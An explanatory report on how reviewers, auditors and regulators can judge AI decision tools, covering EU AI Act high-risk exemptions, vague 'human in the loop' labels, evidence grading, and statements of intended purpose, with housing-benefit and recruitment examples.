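# What evidence a reviewer needs to govern an AI system: its intended purpose, its real use, and what the people overseeing it can change

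## What does it mean to review an AI system, and what counts as evidence?

Reviewing an AI system means judging whether an organisation may use it, and on what terms. Compliance officers do this before a purchase, auditors do it for managers or for the public, and regulators do it when they enforce the law. Few of them watch the system at work for long, so they rely on the descriptions, files, logs, demonstrations and test results that other people show them. The quality of a review therefore depends on the facts that reach the reviewer and her grounds for trusting them.

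A compliance officer in a city's welfare department might have to approve or reject a tool that her director wants to use to rank housing benefit applications. The vendor has told her only that the tool is "AI-assisted with human oversight". From that phrase she cannot tell whether the ranking sets the order in which staff open the files or marks the bottom third for refusal. She does not know what information about applicants the tool uses, or whether anyone has tested it on people like the city's applicants. The "human" could be a caseworker who reads every application, a supervisor who glances at a weekly total, or an engineer at the vendor. She does not know whether that person can move an applicant up the list, how many files they handle in a day, or what happens to a family whose application lands at the bottom. Two departments could use the same software, describe it with the same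 phrase, and differ on all of these points.

### The system and the people around it

A model is the trained component. In the housing case, it might be a program that has learned from past applications to score each new one between 0 and 1. The system is the model plus everything that turns the score into something that affects people: the form that collects the data, the rule that converts scores into places in a queue, and the screen on the caseworker's desk. A vendor's accuracy figure usually describes the model. If the screen shows only the top forty files, no test of the model will reveal it. For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and then surveyed 128 practitioners. They point out that breakdowns can arise between components, which makes it hard to tell whether tests of the model are enough.

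The distinction also matters in law. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that rules such as the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, try to give model providers and system providers different duties. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) stress that the Act applies only to systems that fit this definition, so a vendor's "AI-assisted" label does not settle whether the law covers the tool.

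A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If the city buys the housing tool off the shelf, the vendor is the provider and the department is the deployer. If the department commissions the tool and puts it into service under its own name, the department may be both. It is unclear how closely an organisation must direct outsourced development to count as the provider, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) says this part of the definition needs careful analysis.

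The reviewer judges whether the department may use the system at all, while the overseer checks its outputs within the workflow, application by application. People call both of them "reviewers" because both look at something and approve or reject it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use "independent reviewers" for the people who evaluate an organisation's AI agents and "human reviews" for the checks that interrupt an agent's work. Both usages are normal, but "the tool is subject to human review" can then mean either that an auditor examined it once in March or that a caseworker reads every file. Below, the compliance officer is a reviewer and the caseworker is an overseer.

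### The EU AI Act and its dates

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing describes. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring, places its main requirements on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU legislation listed in Annex I (which covers medical devices, toys and lifts, for example), or because its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The Act binds deployers as well as providers who put systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are established, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. The prohibitions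 have applied since February 2025 and the disclosure duties since August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system already in use before its date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

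The housing tool very probably belongs in the high-risk class. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists social welfare systems among the high-risk uses in government. The caseworker's presence does not change that, because under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, summarised in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), human involvement in a decision does not by itself take a system out of the class. A tool's purpose, however, can take it out. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation gives tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example of systems outside the high-risk class whose bias can still shut groups out of public services. Very similar software could therefore carry heavy duties in a benefits office and light ones in a licensing office.

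### Who reviews, and what each decides

An internal compliance officer decides whether her own organisation may use the tool and under what conditions. Internal audit, a separate team, later checks whether the organisation's safeguards worked, including the compliance officer's approval, and reports to senior management or the board. It does not approve tools itself. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard such audits as independent and that the findings are seldom shared outside the organisation.

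An external auditor gives a client an opinion on a stated matter, but the client makes the decision. The EU has a special kind of external auditor, the notified body, which a member state designates to assess whether certain high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. In 2026 the European Union added a list of the system types for which notified bodies may seek designation, and biometric systems are the only Annex III use on it. The provider of a housing-benefit tool assesses its own conformity, so the declaration that the compliance officer receives will be the provider's judgement of its own system.

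Regulators decide whether someone has broken the law and what they must do about it. Under the Act, these are mainly the national market surveillance authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, including many whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to give it access to a system, explain the system, and keep documents. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. A public audit office, such as the UK's National Audit Office, examines government departments on behalf of parliament. It would ask whether the city or ministry ran the benefit lawfully and spent the money well. It would report after the event and leave any remedy to elected politicians.

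### Claim, criterion, evidence

These reviewers have different powers, but they all reason in the same way. Somebody makes a claim, the reviewer measures it against a criterion, and she looks for evidence that the claim meets it. In an audit of a US company's financial controls, for instance, the claim comes from the company's managers: under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* the auditor examines management's own assessment that the controls are effective. (The PCAOB, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies.)

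Owotogbe and colleagues show how precise a claim must be before anyone can check it. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the test images contain a particular kind of noise at a stated severity. The claim is narrow, because passing with noisy images doesn't show that the classifier can handle fog or blur, but it specifies the object, the conditions and the pass mark. The phrase "human oversight" specifies none of these. The compliance officer could ask the vendor and her own department to replace it with a claim such as "Before any refusal, a caseworker reads the full application and can change its rank, and caseworkers correct at least nine in ten wrong rankings." She may think nine in ten is too low, but she can dispute the figure and check whether caseworkers meet it.

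Reviewers have few criteria to judge AI systems against. The EU planned to provide them through official technical standards, and providers who followed the standards would be legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, only one such standard, on providers' quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development. Until they appear, reviewers must often decide for themselves what counts as passing and defend that decision.

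The evidence may also fail to settle the matter, and a reviewer needs a way to record that. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an audit of Lita, an AI companion, in which researchers compared the system's descriptions of itself with users' judgements of those descriptions, the system's logs and its source code. They marked each claim as supported, contradicted or, when the records were not enough to decide, unresolved. The comparison could expose cases where users accepted a claim although the mechanism behind it had not run. The evidence on the housing tool is currently unresolved.

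### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that would turn up whether or not a claim is true does little to support it. Reviewers can rank kinds of evidence by how hard each would be to produce if the claim were false.

| Kind of evidence | In the housing case | What it would take to produce it if the claim were false |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The vendor writes that staff oversee every ranking | Writing the sentence |
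| Document | A signed procedure requires a caseworker to read each file | Writing a procedure that nobody follows |
| System record | A log shows when staff opened each file and changed each rank | Altering the log, or having staff click through files unread |
| Observation | The reviewer sits beside caseworkers for a day | Coaching the staff for that day |
| Independent test | An outsider slips wrongly ranked applications into the queue | Catching the errors, which is the work itself |

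The reasoning can be put in numbers with Bayes' rule: the odds that a claim is true, after seeing a piece of evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

The figures here are invented. Suppose a vendor with real oversight would mention oversight 99 times in 100, and a vendor without it would do so 95 times in 100. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so a reviewer who was 50% confident that the oversight is real becomes 51% confident. Suppose instead that she draws twenty files herself and finds in every one a caseworker's specific reasons for keeping or changing the rank. If a department with real oversight could show her such files nine times in ten, and one without it once in twenty, the ratio is 18, and her confidence rises from 50% to about 95%.

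Financial auditors learned from experience to rank evidence in a similar way. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. It also treats a company's electronic information as more reliable when the company's controls over that information work. An earlier version, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, also rates evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from internal sources only.

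The order is a rule of thumb. A statement deserves more weight when whoever makes it can be penalized for lying, as a company can be for giving the AI Office misleading information in reply to a request. Reliable evidence can also be irrelevant. A laboratory's careful test of the scoring model would be very reliable but would not show what powers the caseworker has. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* separates relevance from reliability in this way, and advises auditors to supplement weaker evidence with more from other sources and to require better evidence where the risk is higher.

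Logs need particular care because they look like plain fact. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could have altered them without anyone noticing. An AI agent's own account of what it did has the lowest grade. Logs that the provider controls rank higher because the agent cannot rewrite them, although the provider can. Records in a tamper-evident register with an outside witness rank higher still because later changes would show. Records generated by protected hardware rank highest because the hardware guards against fabrication when the record is created.

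A record can have the highest grade and still cover only part of the facts. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of 3,413 public addresses whose operator had to exclude 82 because it might not have read them to the end; in 74 of those, the reading had stopped exactly at the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital fingerprint of a page cut off this way is genuine, but it verifies only the part before the cut. They propose that each important record carry a note of whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what its makers left out and why. The housing department's log might accurately list every application a caseworker opened, but it would omit applicants whose files nobody opened, and they could be the ones who matter most.

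What a reviewer can collect also depends on her access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish querying a system from outside, inspecting the model's internals, and seeing the surrounding material such as code, data and internal test results. A city compliance officer will rarely get the model's internals, but she can usually get her own department's records and spend an afternoon with its caseworkers. Those are more useful than the internals for checking a claim about oversight.

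### Design and operation

Auditors call any step that should prevent or catch an error a control. Human oversight is a control, and it can fail in its design or in its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the error when a competent person with the necessary authority carries it out as written. It operates if such people did carry it out that way throughout the period in question. The older US standard on auditing financial controls, which is on the website of the SEC, the US securities regulator, has separate headings for testing design and operation.

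Suppose the housing department requires a caseworker to read every application, and the software lets her change any rank. This control is well designed, but it may hardly operate if she has three hundred files to clear by five o'clock. Or suppose caseworkers must confirm that each file's place in the queue matches its score, and the log records a confirmation for every file. That control operates perfectly but cannot catch a wrong score, because it only compares the rank with the score that produced it.

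The two questions need different evidence. A reviewer can judge design from the procedure and the software, preferably by following one application from the form to the decision letter. To judge operation, she needs a sample from across the period, since one good morning is weak evidence about the others. The compliance officer can't get that sample for a tool that nobody has used yet. She can wait until it has an operating history, but Verma and colleagues warn that when auditors look only after deployment, harm can spread before anyone corrects it. A sensible compromise is to approve the tool for a few months and a limited number of applications, and to settle beforehand which records the department will keep and what result would end the trial. Her finding will hold only for the tool and the conditions she examined, so she needs fresh evidence if the vendor replaces the model or the department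 extends the ranking to another benefit with different applicants.

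## Why is it not enough to be told that a system is "decision support" or has a "human in the loop"?

A reviewer learns from the label "decision support" that a person signs the decision, but not what the software contributed. The label applies both to a program that looks up the relevant paragraph of the housing code and to one that puts "refuse" in red beside a family's name. It also does not account for applicants whose files no caseworker ever opens.

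"Human in the loop" is more exact in its strict sense, which requires a person to act before an output takes effect. (With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in.) But many people use the term loosely. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical definition that asks only for "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and criticizes it as too vague to mean anything in practice. A clerk who types in the applicants' addresses would satisfy it. Even the strict sense leaves most of the compliance officer's questions open. A caseworker who must click "confirm" before a refusal goes out is in the loop even if she has seen only the score and not the application, and even if the software gives her no other button.

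### What an organisation gains from the label

Some legal duties apply only when a machine has decided alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but the person must then have safeguards, such as the chance to have a human review the case. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. If a caseworker makes the decision, the department can argue that it owes the applicant none of these duties.

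Anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Only the further right to learn the logic depends on automation, so Wilson and colleagues go too far when they write that the right of access itself applies only to solely automated decisions. Their concern still holds, because an applicant could receive a complete copy of her data and not learn how the software turned it into a low rank. They point to a similar incentive in the AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal on compensation for harm, since withdrawn. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, and so would have rewarded companies for mentioning a human without describing what the human did.

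Vendors have more to gain from such a description under the AI Act. A system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk class if it only assists in certain limited ways. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), none of the high-risk obligations then apply to the provider or the deployer. The provider does not have to compile the technical documentation and declare conformity. The deployer does not have to assign competent overseers or, as Data Protection Report (2026) notes, inform the people it makes decisions about. If a promise of human oversight were enough to earn the exemption, a vendor could avoid the duty to provide for oversight by promising it.

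Many vendors probably use these phrases out of habit, but a reviewer can't tell from the phrase whether a vendor's choice was calculated, and she would need the same facts either way.

### How the Commission reads the exemptions

The Commission's draft of 19 May 2026 would remove most of the label's legal value. Under paragraph 70, the only thing that matters for Annex III is whether the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, includes one of the listed uses. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so it does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human involvement has only a limited role under paragraph 71, where a provider may cite the human's part in the work as evidence that the system's own task is minor, but adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough.

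Article 6(3) of the Act lists four kinds of minor task. A system that performs any one of them qualifies for an exemption, and the provider need not separately show that it is harmless. The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly because they loosen rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the Article's general condition that the system should not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. A system meets this condition if it does not affect the substance of the decision, and thereby its outcome, whether a person or a machine makes it.

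| Exempt task | Example the Commission accepts | What it would not accept |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking, or marking material as "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed piece of work | Substituting a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality control | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
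| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefit | Recommending an outcome in the particular case |

The Commission's example of a visa office shows where sorting documents becomes judging them. The software scans each visa file, converts it to text, sorts the items into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and flags exact duplicates. That could qualify as a narrow procedural task. It would no longer qualify if the software evaluated documents to rank them, filtered out or hid any, labelled material "useful" or "less useful", or suggested next steps or an assessment of the applicant's credibility.

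Software can file a document under "travel itinerary" by identifying what kind of document it is, but to label one "less useful" it has to judge what the officer ought to conclude from the file, which is her job. Misfiling a document also does less harm than hiding it. An officer who finds a bank statement in the wrong folder has lost a minute, but if the software has hidden the statement, she can read everything else carefully and still decide without it. Limiting removal to exact duplicates matters for the same reason. Software that removes near-duplicates has to judge which differences are important, and the second version of an employer's letter, with a corrected salary, might be the one the officer needs.

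The exemption for preparatory tasks comes closest to what vendors mean by "decision support". The Commission accepts a system that supplies general information, but not one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, because it considers that such an output plays a decisive role. This depends on the kind of output, so a provider could not keep the exemption by showing that staff reject half of the recommendations. The Commission also considers how close the task is to the final human decision. Closeness alone is a poor guide, because an early step can matter more than a late one if nobody afterwards sees what it removed. The general test of material influence should cover such a step, but a provider who reads only the passage on closeness could miss this.

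Only the exemption for detecting patterns depends on the quality of human review. It lets a system compare a finished assessment with earlier ones and flag a discrepancy, which may lead a person to change the result. The Commission requires that person's review to be meaningful and comprehensive, and to cover both the elements behind the original assessment and the system's finding. The system must also explain the discrepancy. The label "decision support" or "human in the loop" does not show whether a person reviews the output in this way.

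Small differences in what a system does can determine whether it qualifies for the exemption. Data Protection Report cites the Commission's example of software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter has already listed the tasks and necessary skills, the software may qualify. If the software works out the necessary skills from a general description, it does not qualify, because it is helping to decide who can get the job, even though a recruiter is still "in the loop".

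A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The Commission uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, and neither is a customs system that assesses the risk of a consignment from its route and container number. A tool that scores housing applicants on their personal circumstances almost certainly is. The compliance officer's vendor would therefore fail on two grounds, because its tool both ranks and profiles, regardless of how many caseworkers are involved.

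A vendor might divide the tool into modules that extract data from the forms, compare households with the eligibility rules, and arrange the queue, and describe each as a small clerical step. Under paragraph 75, the Commission would assess the modules as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence individual decisions. The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI components act through linked steps. A module keeps its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape or feed the outputs that influence the case. A reviewer should therefore ask where each module's output goes next.

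### An exemption that providers grant themselves

The provider decides for itself whether a system is exempt, without advance approval from any authority. It documents its assessment before the system goes on the market and registers the system in an EU database. The assessment should state the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment at any time, order the provider to bring a wrongly exempted system into compliance, and penalise a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

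The 2026 amendment kept this arrangement. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration of exempted systems crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and the regulation reduces only the amount of information that providers must enter. Providers must still document their assessment, and national authorities should be able to request that documentation. The amending articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add three paragraphs to Article 6 and leave the four exemptions unchanged. Two of the new paragraphs concern what counts as a safety component, and the third concerns products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference.

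The compliance officer can therefore ask the vendor whether it regards the tool as outside Annex III, exempt under a named condition, or high-risk. This is more useful than asking whether there is a human in the loop, because each answer commits the vendor to something she can check. If the vendor says the tool is exempt, there should be a written assessment and a database entry. The Commission encourages buyers to look for the entry, but its draft says only that authorities can demand the assessment, so she should make a copy a condition of the contract. She can't yet treat a missing entry as a breach, because the rules for Annex III systems apply only from December 2027.

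The Commission may still change its reading. It extended the consultation to 23 July 2026, and on that day sixteen arbitral institutions, including the International Chamber of Commerce's court of arbitration, sent a joint letter. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, they warned that the draft could place duties on the wrong actors and obscure who is accountable for decisions made with AI. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. Even a final version would be the Commission's interpretation, which courts need not follow. The four exemptions, the condition about material influence and the exclusion of profiling are in the statute itself, so a reviewer can rely on them more safely than on any single example.

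### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on a version of the "decision support" argument under the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for its data on her and an explanation. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

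In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's choice counted as a decision. The agency would then owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

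The judgment shifts attention from who signs the decision to how much weight the score carries, but it sets no threshold. The finding before the Court was that lenders refused people with low scores in "almost all cases", so the judgment doesn't settle what would follow if they refused seven in ten. Agreement between score and outcome is also ambiguous evidence, because lenders might refuse the same people without any score if their incomes are too low for the loan. The informative cases are those in which the score conflicts with the rest of the file.

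The test also differs from the one in Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which depends on the task the provider, before selling the system, intends it to perform. The *SCHUFA* test depends on how heavily the people who receive the output rely on it. A vendor could honestly sell a tool as background information while caseworkers in one city treat its output as decisive, and the city could then have an Article 22 problem with a tool that the vendor had properly exempted. In *SCHUFA*, one company calculated the score and passed it to another. The Court did not decide whether its reasoning extends to a department that calculates the score itself and follows it almost every time, but it probably would, since the applicant is no better protected.

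In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling suggests that a reviewer could test a vendor's claim that a score is only "support" by asking whether anyone could give a refused applicant that explanation.

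### Is the loop itself misleading?

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", after greenwashing, for mentioning a human to present a system in the best light, and they blame the metaphor as well as the people who use it. In the early engineering literature, the loop was an actual circuit in which a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a motor, and the motor changes what the sensor detects. A human operator can take a place in that circuit. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is merely kept informed. The phrase "human in the loop" carries the authority of the engineering term, even though the person may only be kept informed. They add that a decision system has no such circuit, because information comes from many places and the decision is not routinely sent back to them.

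They accept the word for control systems, such as remotely operated machines, and for interactive machine learning, in which people's corrections help improve a model. But they point out that a learning loop is not designed for oversight, and that such learning systems are far from being used in consequential decisions. They are also dissatisfied with the reversed phrase "computers in the loop", which some writers prefer, because it still reduces many possible arrangements of people and machines to one line.

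The ambiguity that Wilson and colleagues describe is real, and it can mislead without anyone intending it. A supervisor who receives a weekly total of refusals is in the loop in the ordinary office sense, and a vendor who reports this is telling the truth. Wilson and colleagues' argument about the missing circuit is weaker. Words often take on meanings beyond the diagrams they came from, and a reviewer can check whether a person must act before the output takes effect even if the process is not a literal loop. Dropping the metaphor would not solve the problem either. The vendor of the housing tool wrote "AI-assisted with human oversight", which doesn't mention a loop and is just as uninformative. Wilson and colleagues do not test whether readers misunderstand "human in the loop" more often than other phrases; they plan surveys and fieldwork on how people in these roles describe their work.

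Careless use of "human in the loop" causes most of the harm, and the metaphor makes careless use easy. Whichever is to blame, Wilson and colleagues give sound advice. They tell readers to ask whether the human takes part in training or in live decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. This finding undermines the assumption that adding a person always helps, but it does not show that the person is useless, because the pair can still do better than the weaker of the two alone.

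They suspect humanwashing wherever the human has no evident effect, but this inference needs care. An overseer may have little visible effect because the system is very accurate or because the overseer approves everything unread. To find out which, the reviewer needs cases in which the system was wrong.

### People sold as software

Companies can also mislabel in the opposite direction, by claiming that AI does work that people do. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC brought a parallel civil case. Nate offered to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. According to the prosecutors, Saniger told investors that AI did this without human intervention except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million, while the rate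 of automation was effectively zero and workers in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The indictment alone does not prove these allegations.

Like the compliance officer, the investors did not know who did what, or in what share of cases. An accurate record of whether software or a person completed each transaction would have answered this question for Nate and would answer much of it for the housing tool. When human work is concealed, a reviewer who measures the system's accuracy is measuring the workers' accuracy, and the result may not hold when the company replaces them or switches on the software. The workers also see customers' data, and her file will not identify them.

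### When a label is a fair starting point

Reviewers still need labels, because they can't examine everything. Suppose the city runs 72 AI tools and a full review takes five working days. One officer would need 360 working days, about a year and a half, and the tool that ranks families might be the seventieth she reached. If she first sorts the tools by short descriptions and finds twelve that score, rank or recommend something about people, she can review those properly in sixty days. The Commission defends the Act's closed list in Annex III on similar grounds, as a way to target the rules and spare most AI systems in the listed areas an unnecessary burden.

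Labels that name the system's task serve this purpose best. The officer can check in a demonstration whether the software "transcribes calls" or "ranks applicants." Whether it "has a human in the loop" depends on the workplace, and a vendor who sells the same tool to forty cities can't know whether that is true in hers. A registered exemption also deserves more weight than a line in a brochure, because misclassifying a system to avoid the rules can bring a penalty. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) makes a related point about the Act's separate duty to label AI-generated content, which is that the people most responsible for fraud are the least likely to apply the label. Labels that vendors choose for themselves are likewise less reliable when the vendor is dishonest.

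The officer should also be quicker to increase scrutiny because of a label than to reduce it. Fully reviewing a harmless tool because its description sounded alarming wastes a week, but letting a harmful one through because the vendor mentioned a human can hurt applicants for years. She should therefore never move a tool into the lighter group solely because it has a human in the loop.

She can check the lighter group by drawing ten of its sixty tools at random and spending an hour on each. If twelve of the sixty had misleading descriptions, a sample of ten would miss all twelve about 9% of the time. If only three did, it would miss all three about 57% of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that mislabelling is not widespread, but it could easily miss a few mislabelled tools. If one of the ten turns out to rank people, she should next examine the other tools from the same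 vendor.

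## What must a statement of intended purpose say?

A vendor has to settle what its tool is for before it can claim that the tool is exempt or outside Annex III. Article 3(12) of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies that use in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation, which is its record of how it built and tested the system and how the system meets the rules.

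Only the provider's intention determines a system's intended purpose. If a manager buys a CV-sorting tool hoping it will help her choose whom to dismiss, its intended purpose stays the same, although her employer may take on new duties if she uses it that way. A reviewer reads the provider's intention from what it has told customers and authorities, including in sales slides as well as the manual. If the manual describes a tool that files CVs by job category but the slides promise to "reject weak candidates in seconds", the provider can't dismiss the slides by pointing to the manual. The word "statements" probably also covers a written answer in a tender and perhaps a remark at a trade fair, but a reviewer can only use a remark that somebody recorded.

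The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. An accuracy figure therefore means little until the reader knows which use it refers to. For example, a tool's good record of finding applicants worth interviewing is not evidence that it can choose which employees to dismiss.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It does not require bad intent. A tired recruiter who rejects everyone scoring below 50 without opening their applications fits the definition, and so does a company that connects the tool to its email software, which then sends the rejections automatically. Unlike an intended use, a foreseeable misuse cannot by itself put a system in the high-risk class. The provider of a high-risk system must still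 warn deployers of circumstances in which such misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

### The sales pitch and the small print

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover intended purpose in paragraphs 10 to 14 of their general principles. Paragraph 10 restates the two definitions. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and envisaged use clearly enough to leave no ambiguity about its scope. If they intend the system for several contexts, they should describe each one.

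Paragraph 12 covers providers that present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if the system can perform them and the provider could reasonably foresee them. This applies to general-purpose systems too, such as a chatbot that drafts letters and can also rate CVs. A provider can exclude the high-risk uses, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

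If a chatbot's terms prohibit use in recruitment but the vendor's website shows a manager asking it for the five best candidates, recruitment is still part of the chatbot's purpose under the draft. A reviewer could establish this with one screenshot of the terms and one of the website.

The draft arguably goes further than the statute. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, and a chatbot company could fairly argue that failing to forbid a use is not the same as intending it. The Commission seems to reason that a provider who advertises a tool for everything has specified everything. That is persuasive against a vendor who writes "for every task in your HR department" and weaker against one who writes "a helpful assistant". Until the Court of Justice settles the point, a reviewer has a stronger case when the advertising names the high-risk use, because the statute mentions sales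 materials.

### When the buyer changes the purpose

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without having built anything. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current text, under which this happens in three situations:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
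- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

An employer can easily become an AI system's provider by accident when hiring. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a company can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or by creating an agent that sifts CVs. Whether it does seems to depend on how the vendor presented the tool. If the vendor promoted its chatbot for recruitment, the chatbot was already high-risk and the vendor is its provider. If the vendor consistently excluded recruitment,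 an employer who uses the chatbot to sift CVs has changed its purpose and takes over the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may draw this line differently.

The new provider then has to document a system that somebody else built. The original provider must normally help. Since the July 2026 amendment to Article 25, this help explicitly includes sufficient technical documentation, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A compliance officer who discovers that the personnel department already rates CVs with a chatbot should therefore check immediately for such a clause. If there is a clear one, her company may have a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to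 fulfil them. It would usually do better to stop using the chatbot this way, or to buy a system whose provider accepts that purpose.

### Rewriting "AI-powered hiring assistant"

The phrase "AI-powered hiring assistant" fits almost any recruitment software. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide AI-assisted screening into five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers it can compare, scores each applicant against the job, and ranks the applicants into a shortlist. A person then makes the final decision. An "assistant" could do only the first stage or every stage except the last. The difference also matters in law, because Annex III covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

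A vendor could replace the phrase with the following statement. The product and all its figures are invented.

| Element | What the vendor writes | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | It helps recruiters choose whom to invite to a first interview for warehouse and shop jobs | A brochure that offers it for choosing whom to dismiss |
| People affected | Adults who apply for those jobs in Ireland or Germany | A published case study about school-leavers in Spain |
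| Inputs | The CV and job description, in English or German; the applicant's name, photograph and date of birth do not affect the score | A score that changes when only the name changes |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100 and a list of every applicant in order of score | A test applicant who is missing from the list |
| User | Recruiters who have completed the vendor's half-day course; the software admits nobody else | An account that works without the course |
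| Conditions of use | A recruiter reads each application before the company rejects anyone; the software cannot send rejections | A setting that sends rejections automatically |
| Excluded uses | Promotion, dismissal, and jobs outside warehouses and shops | A sales demonstration that rates current staff |
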